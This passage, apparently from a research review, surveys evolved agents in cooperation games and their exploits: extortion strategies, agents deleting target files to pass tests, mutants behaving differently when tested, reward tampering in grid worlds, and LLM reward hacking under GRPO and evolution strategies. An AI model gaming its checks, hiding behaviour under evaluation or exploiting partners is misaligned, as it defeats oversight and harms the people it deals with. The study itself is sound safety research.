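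Now suppose one of the seven inherits a mutation that makes it stay out of fights. The other six can still beat the thief, so the mutant is just as safe as before, and it can spend all its tokens on friends who give back. It ends up more popular than the defenders and leaves more offspring. The next mutant has the same advantage, and the mutation spreads until too few defenders remain to beat anybody. From then on a defender spends tokens on fights it can't win, and selection removes the last of them. Each mutation raises the fitness of the agent that inherits it, yet the society falls from 262 points to fewer than 20.

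Selection does even less to maintain the defence when no thieves are present during evolution, because no agent needs it. The replies to defectors decayed for the same reason in the prisoner's dilemma populations that Smucker and colleagues studied.

Surprisingly, in the last two rows of the table, evolution that began from the good hand-set strategy produced worse agents than evolution that began from random values. The gap was large when thieves were present (19.6 against 71.5). The search seems to have got stuck partway between defending and hoarding.

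Selecting whole groups, as Ladley and colleagues did, would in principle remove the free rider's advantage, but nobody has yet reported trying it on these agents. A different fitness measure can at least produce agents that take sides. Skaggs and Crandall fitted community agents to records of human play, and in one game three of the four agents joined a person's fight against another player.

### Cooperation alongside aggression

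The thieves came from outside and had not evolved in any population. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) asked whether aggression would survive in the Junior High Game if it had to compete with other strategies. They used *replicator dynamics*, in which each strategy's share of the population grows or shrinks depending on how its earnings compare with the average. For example, a strategy that holds 10% of the population and earns a fifth more than average would hold 12% in the next generation. Unlike a genetic algorithm, this process never produces new strategies. The researchers wrote all the strategies, and no human players took part.

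They varied how much a player could find out about the others:

- When players could react only to the behaviour of society as a whole, cooperation collapsed. The strategy of keeping every token could invade all the others, and none could displace it.
- When players could remember how each partner had treated them, strategies that returned gifts and attacks did well. But so did a "parasite" that spends all its tokens attacking a weak target until little is left to take, then moves on to another. Parasites settled at 30–40% of the population and stayed there.
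- When players could also see how others treated each other, most societies became cooperative and productive. Depending on the norms a society started with, however, it often paid to exploit weaker players now and then.

Parasites probably stop spreading eventually because each new one leaves fewer victims for the rest. This result is less reassuring than the one from the eighteen games, where the evolved agents hardly attacked at all. It also looks more like how people play this game, with a lot of giving and some aggression.

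Skaggs (2025), in *Toward Understanding Multi-Agent Decision Making in Complex Societies*, concludes that awareness of the community is critical for sustaining cooperation. In the 2026 results, the same awareness also helped players choose whom to exploit, and societies dominated by exploiters often had the highest productivity. A designer who selected for a society's average popularity might therefore end up with agents that exploit its weakest members, who could well be people.

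### Where some simpler behaviours came from

Simpler games have produced other behaviours that matter for how an evolved agent might treat a person, but these behaviours have different origins from the Junior High Game agents.

| Behaviour | Origin | Partners in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful trading in groups | Genetic algorithm | Programs and 24 people |
| Defending friends against thieves | Researchers set the values by hand | Programs |
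| Recognising one's own kind by opening moves | Evolutionary algorithm | Programs |
| Personalities written in words | Selection and mutation, without crossover | Other evolved personalities |
| Extortion | Mathematical derivation | Programs and people |

### Recognising one's own kind

The prisoner's dilemma machines with a handshake come from *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, a study of 164 strategies. The study measures success with the *Moran process*, a simple model of a fixed-size population. In each round, all the players play each other. Then one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, leaves a copy of itself that replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one strategy is left.

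Three of the strategies were evolved specifically for this process. A candidate's fitness was its chance of taking over a population split evenly at the start between its copies and an opponent's, averaged over 150 opponents. Points mattered only insofar as they improved that chance.

Two of the three machines evolved a handshake that nobody had programmed. One opens with cooperate, cooperate, defect. If its partner makes the same three moves, both then cooperate, and the machine retaliates if the partner later defects. Only one other program established cooperation with it, and that took about 20 rounds. The other machine plays cooperate, defect, defect with its own kind before settling into cooperation, and it defects against nearly every other opponent.

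A machine that opened with cooperation alone couldn't distinguish copies of itself from the many other strategies that do the same. An opening defection slightly lowers each machine's score in every match with a copy of itself, but it lets the machine withhold cooperation from all other strategies.

A handshake helps a majority keep others out but does little for a newcomer. Suppose twelve players, each either a handshaker or a tit-for-tat player, all play one another. Leaving out the opening moves, two players of the same kind score 3 points each per round, and a mixed pair, which ends in mutual defection, scores 1 each. With six of each kind, both kinds average about 1.9. With eleven handshakers and one tit-for-tat player, the handshakers average about 2.8 and the tit-for-tat player gets 1. A lone handshaker among eleven tit-for-tat players also gets 1.

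The simulations followed this pattern. In populations of fourteen, a strategy with no advantage would resist a single invader 93% of the time. The two handshakers did so more than 99% of the time, and only a human-designed program that also used a handshake did better. The best invaders were different machines, which were evolved to maximise their own payoff and don't defect first. Starting from a single copy, the most successful one took over the population 21% of the time, compared with 7% expected by chance.

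The third machine evolved with 1% of moves flipped at random, and it has no handshake. It cooperates with any partner that does the same, and it tolerates a few defections before it stops cooperating. A random error can spoil a handshake, which may be why none appeared, although this machine also had fewer states and evolved in a smaller population.

No people played with these machines, but under the machines' rules, a person who cooperated from the start would almost certainly get cooperation twice and then defection, because the third cooperative move fails the test. The same machine would look perfectly cooperative in any trial with copies of itself. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a partner means well, since anyone who knows the three moves can make them.

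The result also shows how much a strategy's success depends on its opponents. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments of different types and found none that did well in all of them.

### Personalities written in words

The genomes in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) are easier for people to understand than a table of moves or a list of states. Each describes a personality in about ten words of English, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals."

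The program turned each description into a strategy by giving it to a language model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, along with the rules of the prisoner's dilemma and the moves of the last two rounds. The model then chose the next move as a person of that character. The program repeated this for all 16 possible histories and stored the moves in a fixed table. To mutate a description, it prompted the model to rephrase it in a more cooperative or a more selfish tone, chosen at random. It did not use crossover. Thirty agents played each other for 1,000 generations, with roulette-wheel selection on average payoff and 5% of moves flipped at random. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times.

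Cooperation rose and fell over the generations. In one run it stayed near 5% of moves for about 300 generations, climbed in stages to about 75% around generation 850, and fell to 15% within about 50 more. The average across all runs was 31%, compared with 50% in a control experiment where mutation changed the table of moves directly. The two versions differed in how mutation worked as well as in what the genome contained, so this doesn't prove that describing personalities in words reduces cooperation. Suzuki and Arita observe that rewording a personality can change behaviour slightly or drastically, and that populations tended to get stuck in long periods of defection.

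The words in agents' descriptions matched their behaviour on average. Agents with "gently" in their description cooperated in about 80% of moves, and agents with "trampling" spent 83% of their rounds in mutual defection. But "caring" and "genuinely" were among the words most associated with defecting while the partner cooperated, as in the description "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings." Agents with "gently" in their description were also among those most often exploited by their partners.

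An agent's description is a poor guide to its behaviour. In the run described above, two personalities that dominated at different times had identical tables of moves, although one valued "collaboration for personal gain and growth" and the other put personal success first "at all costs". The language model's answers also varied from one request to the next, especially for personalities between the extremes, but the program asked only once for each new description and kept the result. Somebody who gave the winning description to the same model again might therefore get a different strategy from the one that had won.

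Neuroscience News' *AI Personalities Evolve in Game Theory Experiment*, a university press release, compares these changes to the dynamics of human societies and quotes Suzuki on "excessively cooperative groups" being replaced by more egocentric agents. The experiment had no human participants, so it did not test this comparison.

The result may also be specific to an old language model. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* assigned personalities to several models instead of evolving them. Agreeableness had by far the strongest influence on cooperation. Personality information tended to make earlier models more cooperative and easier to exploit, while later models cooperated more selectively, particularly with partners who tried to exploit them. The same evolved description could therefore make one model easy to exploit while another remains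 cautious about cooperating.

Researchers have also recently asked language models for whole strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in plain language, and ChatGPT-4o then turned them all into code. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies nearly the same procedure to four newer models, with 75 strategies for each combination of model and prompt style, but each model coded its own strategies. One prompt style disguises the game as an everyday situation such as a trade negotiation. In the 2025 study, the models still wrote recognisably game-theoretic strategies when the prompt avoided the vocabulary of game theory. Code does the same thing every time unless it includes deliberate randomness, so a researcher can at least test the strategy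 that selection favoured.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, used mathematics to find a class of strategies that nobody had evolved or entered in a tournament. With an *extortionate* strategy, a player's long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff is a fixed multiple of the partner's gain, however the partner plays.

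One such strategy needs only four probabilities. It cooperates

- with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation
- never after it cooperated and the partner defected
- with probability 0.538 after it defected and the partner cooperated
- never after mutual defection.

If the partner always cooperates, the long-run share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, *q*, satisfies *q* = 0.692*q* + 0.538(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 0.64. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the extortioner averages 3.73 points a round and the partner 1.91. Compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual defection, the extortioner gains 2.73 and the partner 0.91, a third as much. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1. A partner who cares only about points should therefore cooperate every time and accept the unequal split.

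Two extortioners soon defect against each other permanently, which makes extortion a poor strategy for a whole population. In the Moran process study, an extortionate strategy ranked 16th of 164 in populations of two, but 145th as an invader in populations of fourteen. Extortioners could avoid mutual defection if they recognised each other and cooperated, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because opponents would evolve ways to counteract the recognition.

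Harper and colleagues had suspected that selecting for the difference between the two players' payoffs would produce extortioners. The Moran process study tried this in a single side experiment, with strategies that remember one round. The evolved strategy was very close to the grudger. It cooperated 95% of the time after mutual cooperation and never otherwise. Extortion might still emerge under other conditions.

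#### What people do about it

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds each with a fixed program. Thirty faced an extortionate program, whose strong version used the four probabilities above. The other thirty faced a *generous* program, which also ties the two payoffs together but never earns more than its partner in the long run. The students did not know how long the game would last or whether their partner was a person.

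All the programs rewarded cooperation to a similar degree. A partner who switches from always defecting to always cooperating gains about 0.9 points a round with the strong extortioner and 0.8 with the strongly generous program. If people maximised their earnings, they would cooperate fully with both, and the extortioner would earn 3.73 points to the generous program's 3.

In fact the students cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortioners and in 68% with the generous programs. The payoffs per round for the two strong versions show the effect. (The students' figures come from their average total earnings, less a €10 fee for attending.)

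| Program | Program's payoff | Student's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | €0.19 | about €0.13 |
| Strongly generous | €0.24 | about €0.28 |

The extortioners beat their partners, while the generous programs let their partners win. Across all four programs, the generous ones earned over 18% more than the extortioners. Students' cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners barely rose, and a third of the students playing against them never cooperated in the last ten rounds.

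A student who cooperated 10% less with the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round, while the extortioner lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that the students hadn't had time to learn what paid best, because the generous programs were equally complicated and the students did learn to cooperate with those. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

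The two programs' ranking reversed, which matters to anyone who evolves agents. If the partner model maximised its own earnings, the extortioner would have the higher fitness and the genetic algorithm would select it, but the generous program would have won with these students. The error would come from assuming that people maximise their own earnings, which looks quite harmless in a simulation.

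The experiment lasted about an hour and the stakes were small, so it doesn't show that people always defeat extortion. In later experiments, people tried extortion themselves. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

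Incentives and power also affect whether extortion is profitable. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who extorted earned less from the game than generous players and came out ahead only because of a €10 bonus for being competitive. They also refused to become more cooperative when their partners resisted. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one side had more power and partners could lose their place. The 13 powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, while their partners earned 16.1. The 16 powerful players who didn't extort earned 22.1. An agent that people can't easily refuse or replace might have similar power, in which case their resistance would do much less to make extortion unprofitable.

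## How evolved agents exploit the game, the scoring and the test

The rules allow extortion and last-round betrayal even when they work as the designer intended. Evolved agents can also score well because of faults the designer didn't know about. Such a fault may be an error in the simulated world or the scoring, a pattern in the training cases, or a difference between test conditions and normal operation.

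Most of the classic cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them.

### Faults in the simulated world

In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from blocks. When he tried to evolve swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The cause was Euler's method, which his simulator used to calculate motion. The method divides time into short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step, even though they change continuously. Every step therefore adds a small error, and the errors are larger when the motion is fast.

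A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how large the effect can be. A real one would keep the same energy forever. Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ωΔt)²,

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δt is the length of a step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% over 100 steps. If the weight oscillates thirty times as fast, its energy grows more than 5,000-fold. Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, but a creature that twitched got free energy from the same kind of error, and selection for speed favoured it.

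In later work on soft robots, Cheney and colleagues used a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to exploit this shortcut by having only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program registered a collision. The program then pushed those cells out with a corrective force, and the creatures vibrated across the floor.

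Evolved agents can also exploit faults in an opponent's software. In 1997 a student at the University of Texas entered an evolved player in a class tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It won many games by making a move very far away. The other programs expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

#### Crashing a strategy game

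In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) evolved players to test a game's rules. They say that human testers instinctively look for a balanced style of play, while an AI player quickly finds exploits.

People usually cite the study for a more striking result, that some players evolved ways to crash the game. As the story goes, players that lost were likely to be eliminated, so crashing was better than losing. For example, a player that would lose 60 games in 100 but crashes 40 of them before the end has only 20 recorded losses, although it wins no more often. This exploit needs both a bug that lets a player crash the game and a scoring rule that treats a crash as better than a loss.

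#### A million points at Qbert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks on eight Atari games. In each round, 798 copies of a network, each with its roughly 1.7 million weights randomly shifted, played one game each. The program then averaged the shifts of the 50 best copies, counting higher-ranked copies more, and moved the network by the result. Because the average depended on rank and not on the size of the score, the best copy always contributed about 8% of it, however large its lead.

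In Qbert, the player hops around a set of platforms. The three networks from the longer training runs averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points over 30 test games each. The previous record was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The evolution strategy had found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without making the game advance to the next. Instead, the platforms blink and the player collects points until time runs out. Qbert's original developers hadn't known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version of the game.

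This was unreliable. The bug appeared in only 8 of 30 test games, according to the notes to the code, as copied by liorfuks in *meta_pop*. The average score was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050, which is consistent with the network scoring nearly a million in those 8 games and only a few thousand in each of the other 22. In a typical game it probably played worse than the network that averaged 16,673.

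The evolution strategy also learned to use a known bug. The player lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it and scores points for the kill. The game doesn't count the player's own death, so the player can repeat the trick indefinitely.

### Faults in the scoring

The program GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the software's code. In one set of experiments, a candidate's fitness depended on how closely its output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files. With no target output to compare against, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

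After one candidate deleted the files, fitness scores could not distinguish it from the candidates that merely benefited from the deletion, or a good repair from a bad one. Selection could no longer favour better repairs, yet the recorded scores would have looked like a complete success.

When GenProg was used to repair a sorting program, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because the tests checked only that no numbers were out of order. When the researchers limited each candidate program's processor time, some candidates slept forever, which used none.

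In these cases the scoring code accepted something its author would have rejected on sight. Sometimes the code works correctly but the author has chosen the wrong measure. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far from the ground the creature's lowest block rose. Some creatures evolved a long pole with a heavy head. Instead of jumping, they toppled over head first, which swung their feet high into the air and made their scores nearly ten times as good as before.

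Exploits of the scoring remain common. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people who use AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs using a language model to write the mutations. One user found that the system had created a new type of list with a different meaning of "length". AlphaEvolve's developers had added an automatic critic that caught many known loopholes before a search began, but new ones still commonly appeared during the searches.

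### Patterns in the training cases

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learn during their lifetimes which objects are food and which are poison. They randomly changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that no genome could store the answer. High-scoring networks evolved, but they had almost no connections and did not use most of their sensor input.

The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately. A network could therefore do well by eating every other item without looking at any of them. Randomising the order solved the problem, because this strategy would then be right only half the time. Testing the networks on objects they had never seen would not have revealed the strategy if food and poison still alternated.

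Evolved designs can also exploit the physical conditions of a test. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. He had tested every candidate on the same chip in the same room, so depending on those conditions did not lower a circuit's score.

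### Differences between the test and normal running

Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, so he had to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent.

The copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, which differed from those in normal running. Some mutants copied themselves quickly in normal running but not at all when they received the test inputs. They were therefore rated as slow and survived, and their descendants took over.

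Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, which helped but wasn't enough. The programs copied themselves faster if they performed certain tasks, and some now performed those tasks only at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then still copy itself faster about half the time in normal running. Ofria finally dropped the separate test and tracked the copying rates of whole lines of descent in normal running.

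A mutation only had to make a program's behaviour depend on an input that differed between the two environments. The program did not need to represent that it was being tested. The trustee that returns money only when the investor can see the result works the same way, with visibility as the input.

### From anecdotes to an experiment

The collection doesn't show how often evolution produces exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and selected 32 of the 90 submissions as "greatest hits". Researchers whose searches went as planned had nothing to submit. But Lehman and colleagues also point out that most exploits are never published, because researchers fix the bug and report only the final experiment. They suggest a survey to find out how often such surprises happen.

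Building an exploit into an environment and repeating the search can at least show how often the search finds the exploit in that environment. Nilsen (2021) did this with two small grid worlds in a master's thesis, *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*. Each world gives an agent a fitness score and also records a safety score, which measures how well the agent did the intended task. The algorithms had no access to the safety score.

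| | Rocks and Diamonds | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Push the diamond into the goal area | Walk around and water dry plants |
| Exploit | Flip a switch that makes rocks count as good, then push in everything | Stand on a square that makes every plant look watered |
| Highest possible fitness | 300 | about 54 |
| Good safety score | 93 (the maximum) | about 15 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the diamond adds 1 point at every step it is in the goal area, and each of the three rocks subtracts 1. Flipping the switch makes each rock add 1 point instead, so an agent that flips it and pushes in all four objects earns 4 points a step, compared with 1 for the diamond alone. The same agent's safety score is −2, because that score is calculated as if the switch had not been flipped.

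Nilsen evolved neural networks with four algorithms. NEAT, the closest to an ordinary genetic algorithm, selects for fitness and protects diversity by grouping similar genomes into species. Novelty search ignores fitness and selects agents that behave differently from the others. MAP-Elites and novelty search with local competition both keep the fittest agent for each of many kinds of behaviour. Nilsen ran each algorithm ten times per setting, with a million evaluations per run.

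In Rocks and Diamonds, NEAT's agents learned to tamper. By the end, the best safety score in its population had fallen to 0 on average, and the mean score was about −50. Novelty search found the safe solution and kept it in most runs. The other two methods still had an agent with the full 93 points at the end of all ten runs, although their populations as a whole drifted towards tampering.

These results depended on how the algorithms measured differences in behaviour between agents. In the runs above, Nilsen had them compare where the rocks and the diamond ended up. When they compared only the agents' moves, novelty search failed to keep safe agents. The other two algorithms usually kept some in Rocks and Diamonds but did badly in Tomato Watering, where tampering is much easier than the real task. In all ten runs there, every agent from novelty search with local competition ended up on the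 square that makes the plants look watered. Comparing moves counts different paths to that square as different behaviour, so the agents differed only in how they got there.

Nilsen rightly concludes that algorithms that search for varied behaviour are better at finding and preserving safe solutions, but the designer still has to work out which agent in the population is safe. In Rocks and Diamonds the safe agent has a fitness of 93 and the best tamperer 300, so a designer who picked the agent with the highest fitness would choose the tamperer. The safety score identifies the safe agent, but a designer who could calculate it outside a toy world could have used it as fitness from the start. Nilsen also describes the two environments as minimal safety checks and warns that good results in them don't guarantee good results in a real task.

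The problem also occurs without evolution. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents based on language models in the same suite of grid worlds. Optimising them directly for reward reliably raised the visible score, but the hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes fell.

### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less than reinforcement learning?

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim that evolution strategies are less prone than reinforcement learning to exploiting the reward when fine-tuning language models. Their evolution strategy scores only 30 copies of the model in each round, each with shifted weights. They compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that has the model answer each question several times and makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

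The claim rests on one task, which was to make a model with 7 billion parameters answer more briefly. The reward was

*R* = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

The shortest correct answer to "Name one primary color" is "Red". The reward depends only on length, so "Sky" or three random symbols would score just as well.

Developers often add a penalty to GRPO for moving away from the original model. The table shows rescaled rewards, averaged over four runs per setting. It also shows how much the model's answers changed, measured as KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The averages leave out runs that exploited the reward.

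| Method | Penalty | Reward | Change from original | Nonsense answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 0.867 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, smaller shifts | none | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, larger shifts | none | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

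Without a penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy never did, but it was run only eight times. Even if each run had a 31% chance of producing nonsense, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. A large enough penalty also stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, so the evolution strategy's advantage is that it didn't need a penalty. The comparison measured reward and change from the original model, not the share of correct answers, so it would not directly show whether a model had learned to give wrong answers of the right length.

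Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO introduces randomness at every word or symbol, which gives it many chances to find one that earns an undeserved reward, while an evolution strategy varies the whole model. The second is that an evolution strategy raises the average reward of a group of similar models, and an exploit that works only with very exact weights would lower that average. They say direct evidence for these explanations is still missing.

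If the second explanation is right, averaging over shifted copies protects only against fragile exploits. Suppose honest behaviour earns 0.8 in every copy, and an exploit earns 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. An exploit that works in one copy out of ten averages 0.1 and loses to honest behaviour, but one that works in nine out of ten averages 0.9 and wins. Deleting a target file or keeping the money in the last round might well still work after small changes to the weights. An evolution strategy also found the Qbert exploit, even though it worked in only about a quarter of test games.

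There seems to be no published replication of the brevity experiment so far. Research from 2026 has mostly looked at neighbouring questions:

- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies came close to GRPO on the task being trained, but that the models lost earlier skills. Their weights drifted about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO.
- *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares the two methods with GRPO's penalty switched off, the setting in which GRPO had produced nonsense, but its subject is how the methods change a model.
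- *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions whether forgetting is inevitable, and describes the behaviour of models trained this way as still poorly understood.

Qiu and colleagues took the small change in the model's answers as a sign that it had kept its abilities. The finding on forgetting weakens that inference. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a small change on short questions is not enough to show that a model's other skills are intact.

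The evidence that GRPO can exploit a faulty reward is much stronger. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the reward came from a checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Wrong but accepted answers therefore rose from 39% to 97% of the total. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions. The model already produced many such answers at the start, so GRPO had plenty to reinforce. Training the same model with an evolution strategy and the same faulty checker would test the claim much better than the brevity task does.

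*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies a method closer to an ordinary genetic algorithm. It compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search for loopholes in simulated institutions, using the same reward for both. In the evolutionary search, a language model combines two written strategies and mutates the result, and the highest-scoring strategies survive. Because this search changes the text of a strategy rather than a model's weights, it lacks the protection of averaging over many similar models. AlphaEvolve, where exploits are frequent, also lacks this protection, as do the genetic algorithms in most studies of cooperation, which score each genome on its own.

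### The same faults in a trust game

The following examples are constructed. They use the ten-round trust game from the discussion of fitness, with the agent as trustee.

**A partner model that never retaliates** is a fault in the simulated world. Suppose the partner model sends 10 points every round, regardless of what the agent has returned. An agent that keeps everything earns 300 points over the game, and one that returns half earns 150, so selection on own payoff favours keeping everything. With the investor described earlier, who stops sending after a poor return, the agent that keeps everything would earn 15. A model fitted only to records of games with honest trustees could easily have this fault.

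**A fixed last round.** If every game during evolution lasts ten rounds, an agent can evolve to count the rounds and keep everything in the tenth, which raises its score. Like the alternating food and poison, the fixed length is a pattern in the training cases. If a person then plays twenty rounds with the agent, it still keeps everything in round 10. The person loses what they sent in that round and stops sending. The agent finishes with 200 points, about half the 390 it would have earned by always returning exactly what the person sent.

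An agent's rating can rise without the agent becoming more helpful. Suppose fitness is the average percentage of the tripled sum that the agent returns, and the investor sends 1 point in half the rounds and 10 in the other half.

| Agent | Returns when sent 1 | Returns when sent 10 | Rating | Investor's gain over two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1.5 of 3 | 15 of 30 | 50% | +5.5 |
| Exploiting | 3 of 3 | 3 of 30 | 55% | −5 |

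The exploiting agent gets the higher rating because the formula gives as much weight to a generous return of 3 points as to a stingy return on 30. Replacing the formula with ratings from people would remove this loophole, but an agent that can send messages might then raise its rating with a friendly remark after the last round.

Robots have evolved similar behaviour, using a signal instead of a rating. In experiments by Mitri and colleagues, groups of robots searched for food and avoided poison, and some came to treat a blue light as a sign of food. Competing robots then evolved to show a blue light at the poison.

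An evolved agent can pass a test by recognising it. Suppose the designer checks each candidate with a test investor that always sends 7 points, and discards any candidate that returns less than 7. The investors in ordinary games send 5 or 10. A candidate that returns 7 whenever it receives 21 points, and otherwise keeps as much as it can get away with, passes every time. If the designer varies the amount so that the test looks like an ordinary game, this rule fails. But a candidate that deals honestly in a random half of its games would still pass a single test half the time.

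## Whether an evolved agent aims at cooperation or at the score

An agent can pass a test by recognising it, without wanting to pass. Selection acts only on what candidates do, so agents that behave alike in every scored game have the same fitness, however differently they work inside. Their inner workings matter once they meet a situation that none of those games covered.

### Three agents with the same fitness

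Suppose the investor in the trust game always sends all 10 points, so the agent receives 30 in every round. The scoring software records what each player has at the end of the round, and fitness is the lower of the two amounts. If the agent returns *r*, the human has *r* and the agent has 30 − *r*, so the best return is 15. Three very different agents could all return 15:

- A *rule follower* returns half of whatever it receives. It has no aim.
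- A *partner-valuer* chooses the return that gives it the most inner reward. It counts a point for the partner as worth three of its own until the two players are level, and as worth nothing after that.
- A *score-seeker* predicts what the software will record and chooses the return with the highest recorded score.

These agents part only when something changes. The table shows what each returns if one of two faults appears after training.

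| Situation | Rule follower | Partner-valuer | Score-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Half of every return gets lost on the way, but the software records all of it | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| The software counts every returned point twice | 15 | 15 | 10 |

With the first fault, the partner-valuer returns 20 because only 10 arrives, leaving both players with 10. The other two agents leave the person with 7.5, less than the person sent. With the second fault, the score-seeker returns 10 because the software then records 20 points for each player. A designer would not be able to tell from either fault alone which of the three agents had evolved.

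Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motivations that centre on performing well in training and evaluations. A fitness-seeking system might pursue a high reward in its current task, or deployment regardless of reward. The equivalent in a genetic algorithm would be a candidate that tries to get its genome copied.

Most of the evolved agents in the studies of cooperation are too simple to aim at either cooperation or the score. Axelrod's table of seventy replies contains no goal and no model of the scoring, so it only follows rules, even when it exploits a partner. An exploit is therefore evidence that selection found a fault, but only weak evidence that the agent pursues the score. A good record of cooperation is equally weak evidence that an agent values its partner. The question matters in practice for agents that learn or plan, because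 they can find new ways to reach whatever they pursue.

### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

A designer can give an agent an aim by letting its genome specify an inner reward. The agent learns during its life to collect as much of this reward as it can, but its fitness depends on what it actually earns or achieves. Researchers can then read the evolved reward instead of guessing it from the agent's behaviour.

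#### A taste for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

Moriyama, Kurihara and Numao (2011), in *Evolving Subjective Utilities*, used a genetic algorithm with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each genome held four numbers, which turned a payoff *r* into a utility:

*u*(*r*) = *ar*³ + *br*² + *cr* + *d*.

The agents learned by Q-learning from their utilities and remembered no earlier moves, so they couldn't play tit for tat. Each of the 100 agents played 1,000 games with every other agent, and its fitness was the sum of its payoffs, not of its utilities. The researchers did 100 runs of 10,000 generations each.

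They chose a cubic curve because it can make an agent prefer mutual cooperation to betraying a cooperator (*u*(3) > *u*(5)) and being betrayed to mutual defection (*u*(0) > *u*(1)). An agent with both preferences would prefer to cooperate whatever its partner did.

Mutual cooperation took over in 83 of the 100 runs, with average payoffs above 2.7 points a game. Once it began, it usually spread in fewer than 100 generations. But the best final genome preferred mutual cooperation to betrayal in only five of those 83 runs. In 19 of them, genomes with that preference were always in the minority after the first twenty generations.

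One of the winners had these utilities:

| Outcome for the agent | Payoff | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| It betrays a cooperator | 5 | 15.6 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 15.1 |
| Both defect | 1 | −7.8 |
| Its partner betrays it | 0 | −10 |

The order is the same as for the payoffs, so this agent still faces a prisoner's dilemma. But it averaged 2.95 points a game, very close to the score for full cooperation.

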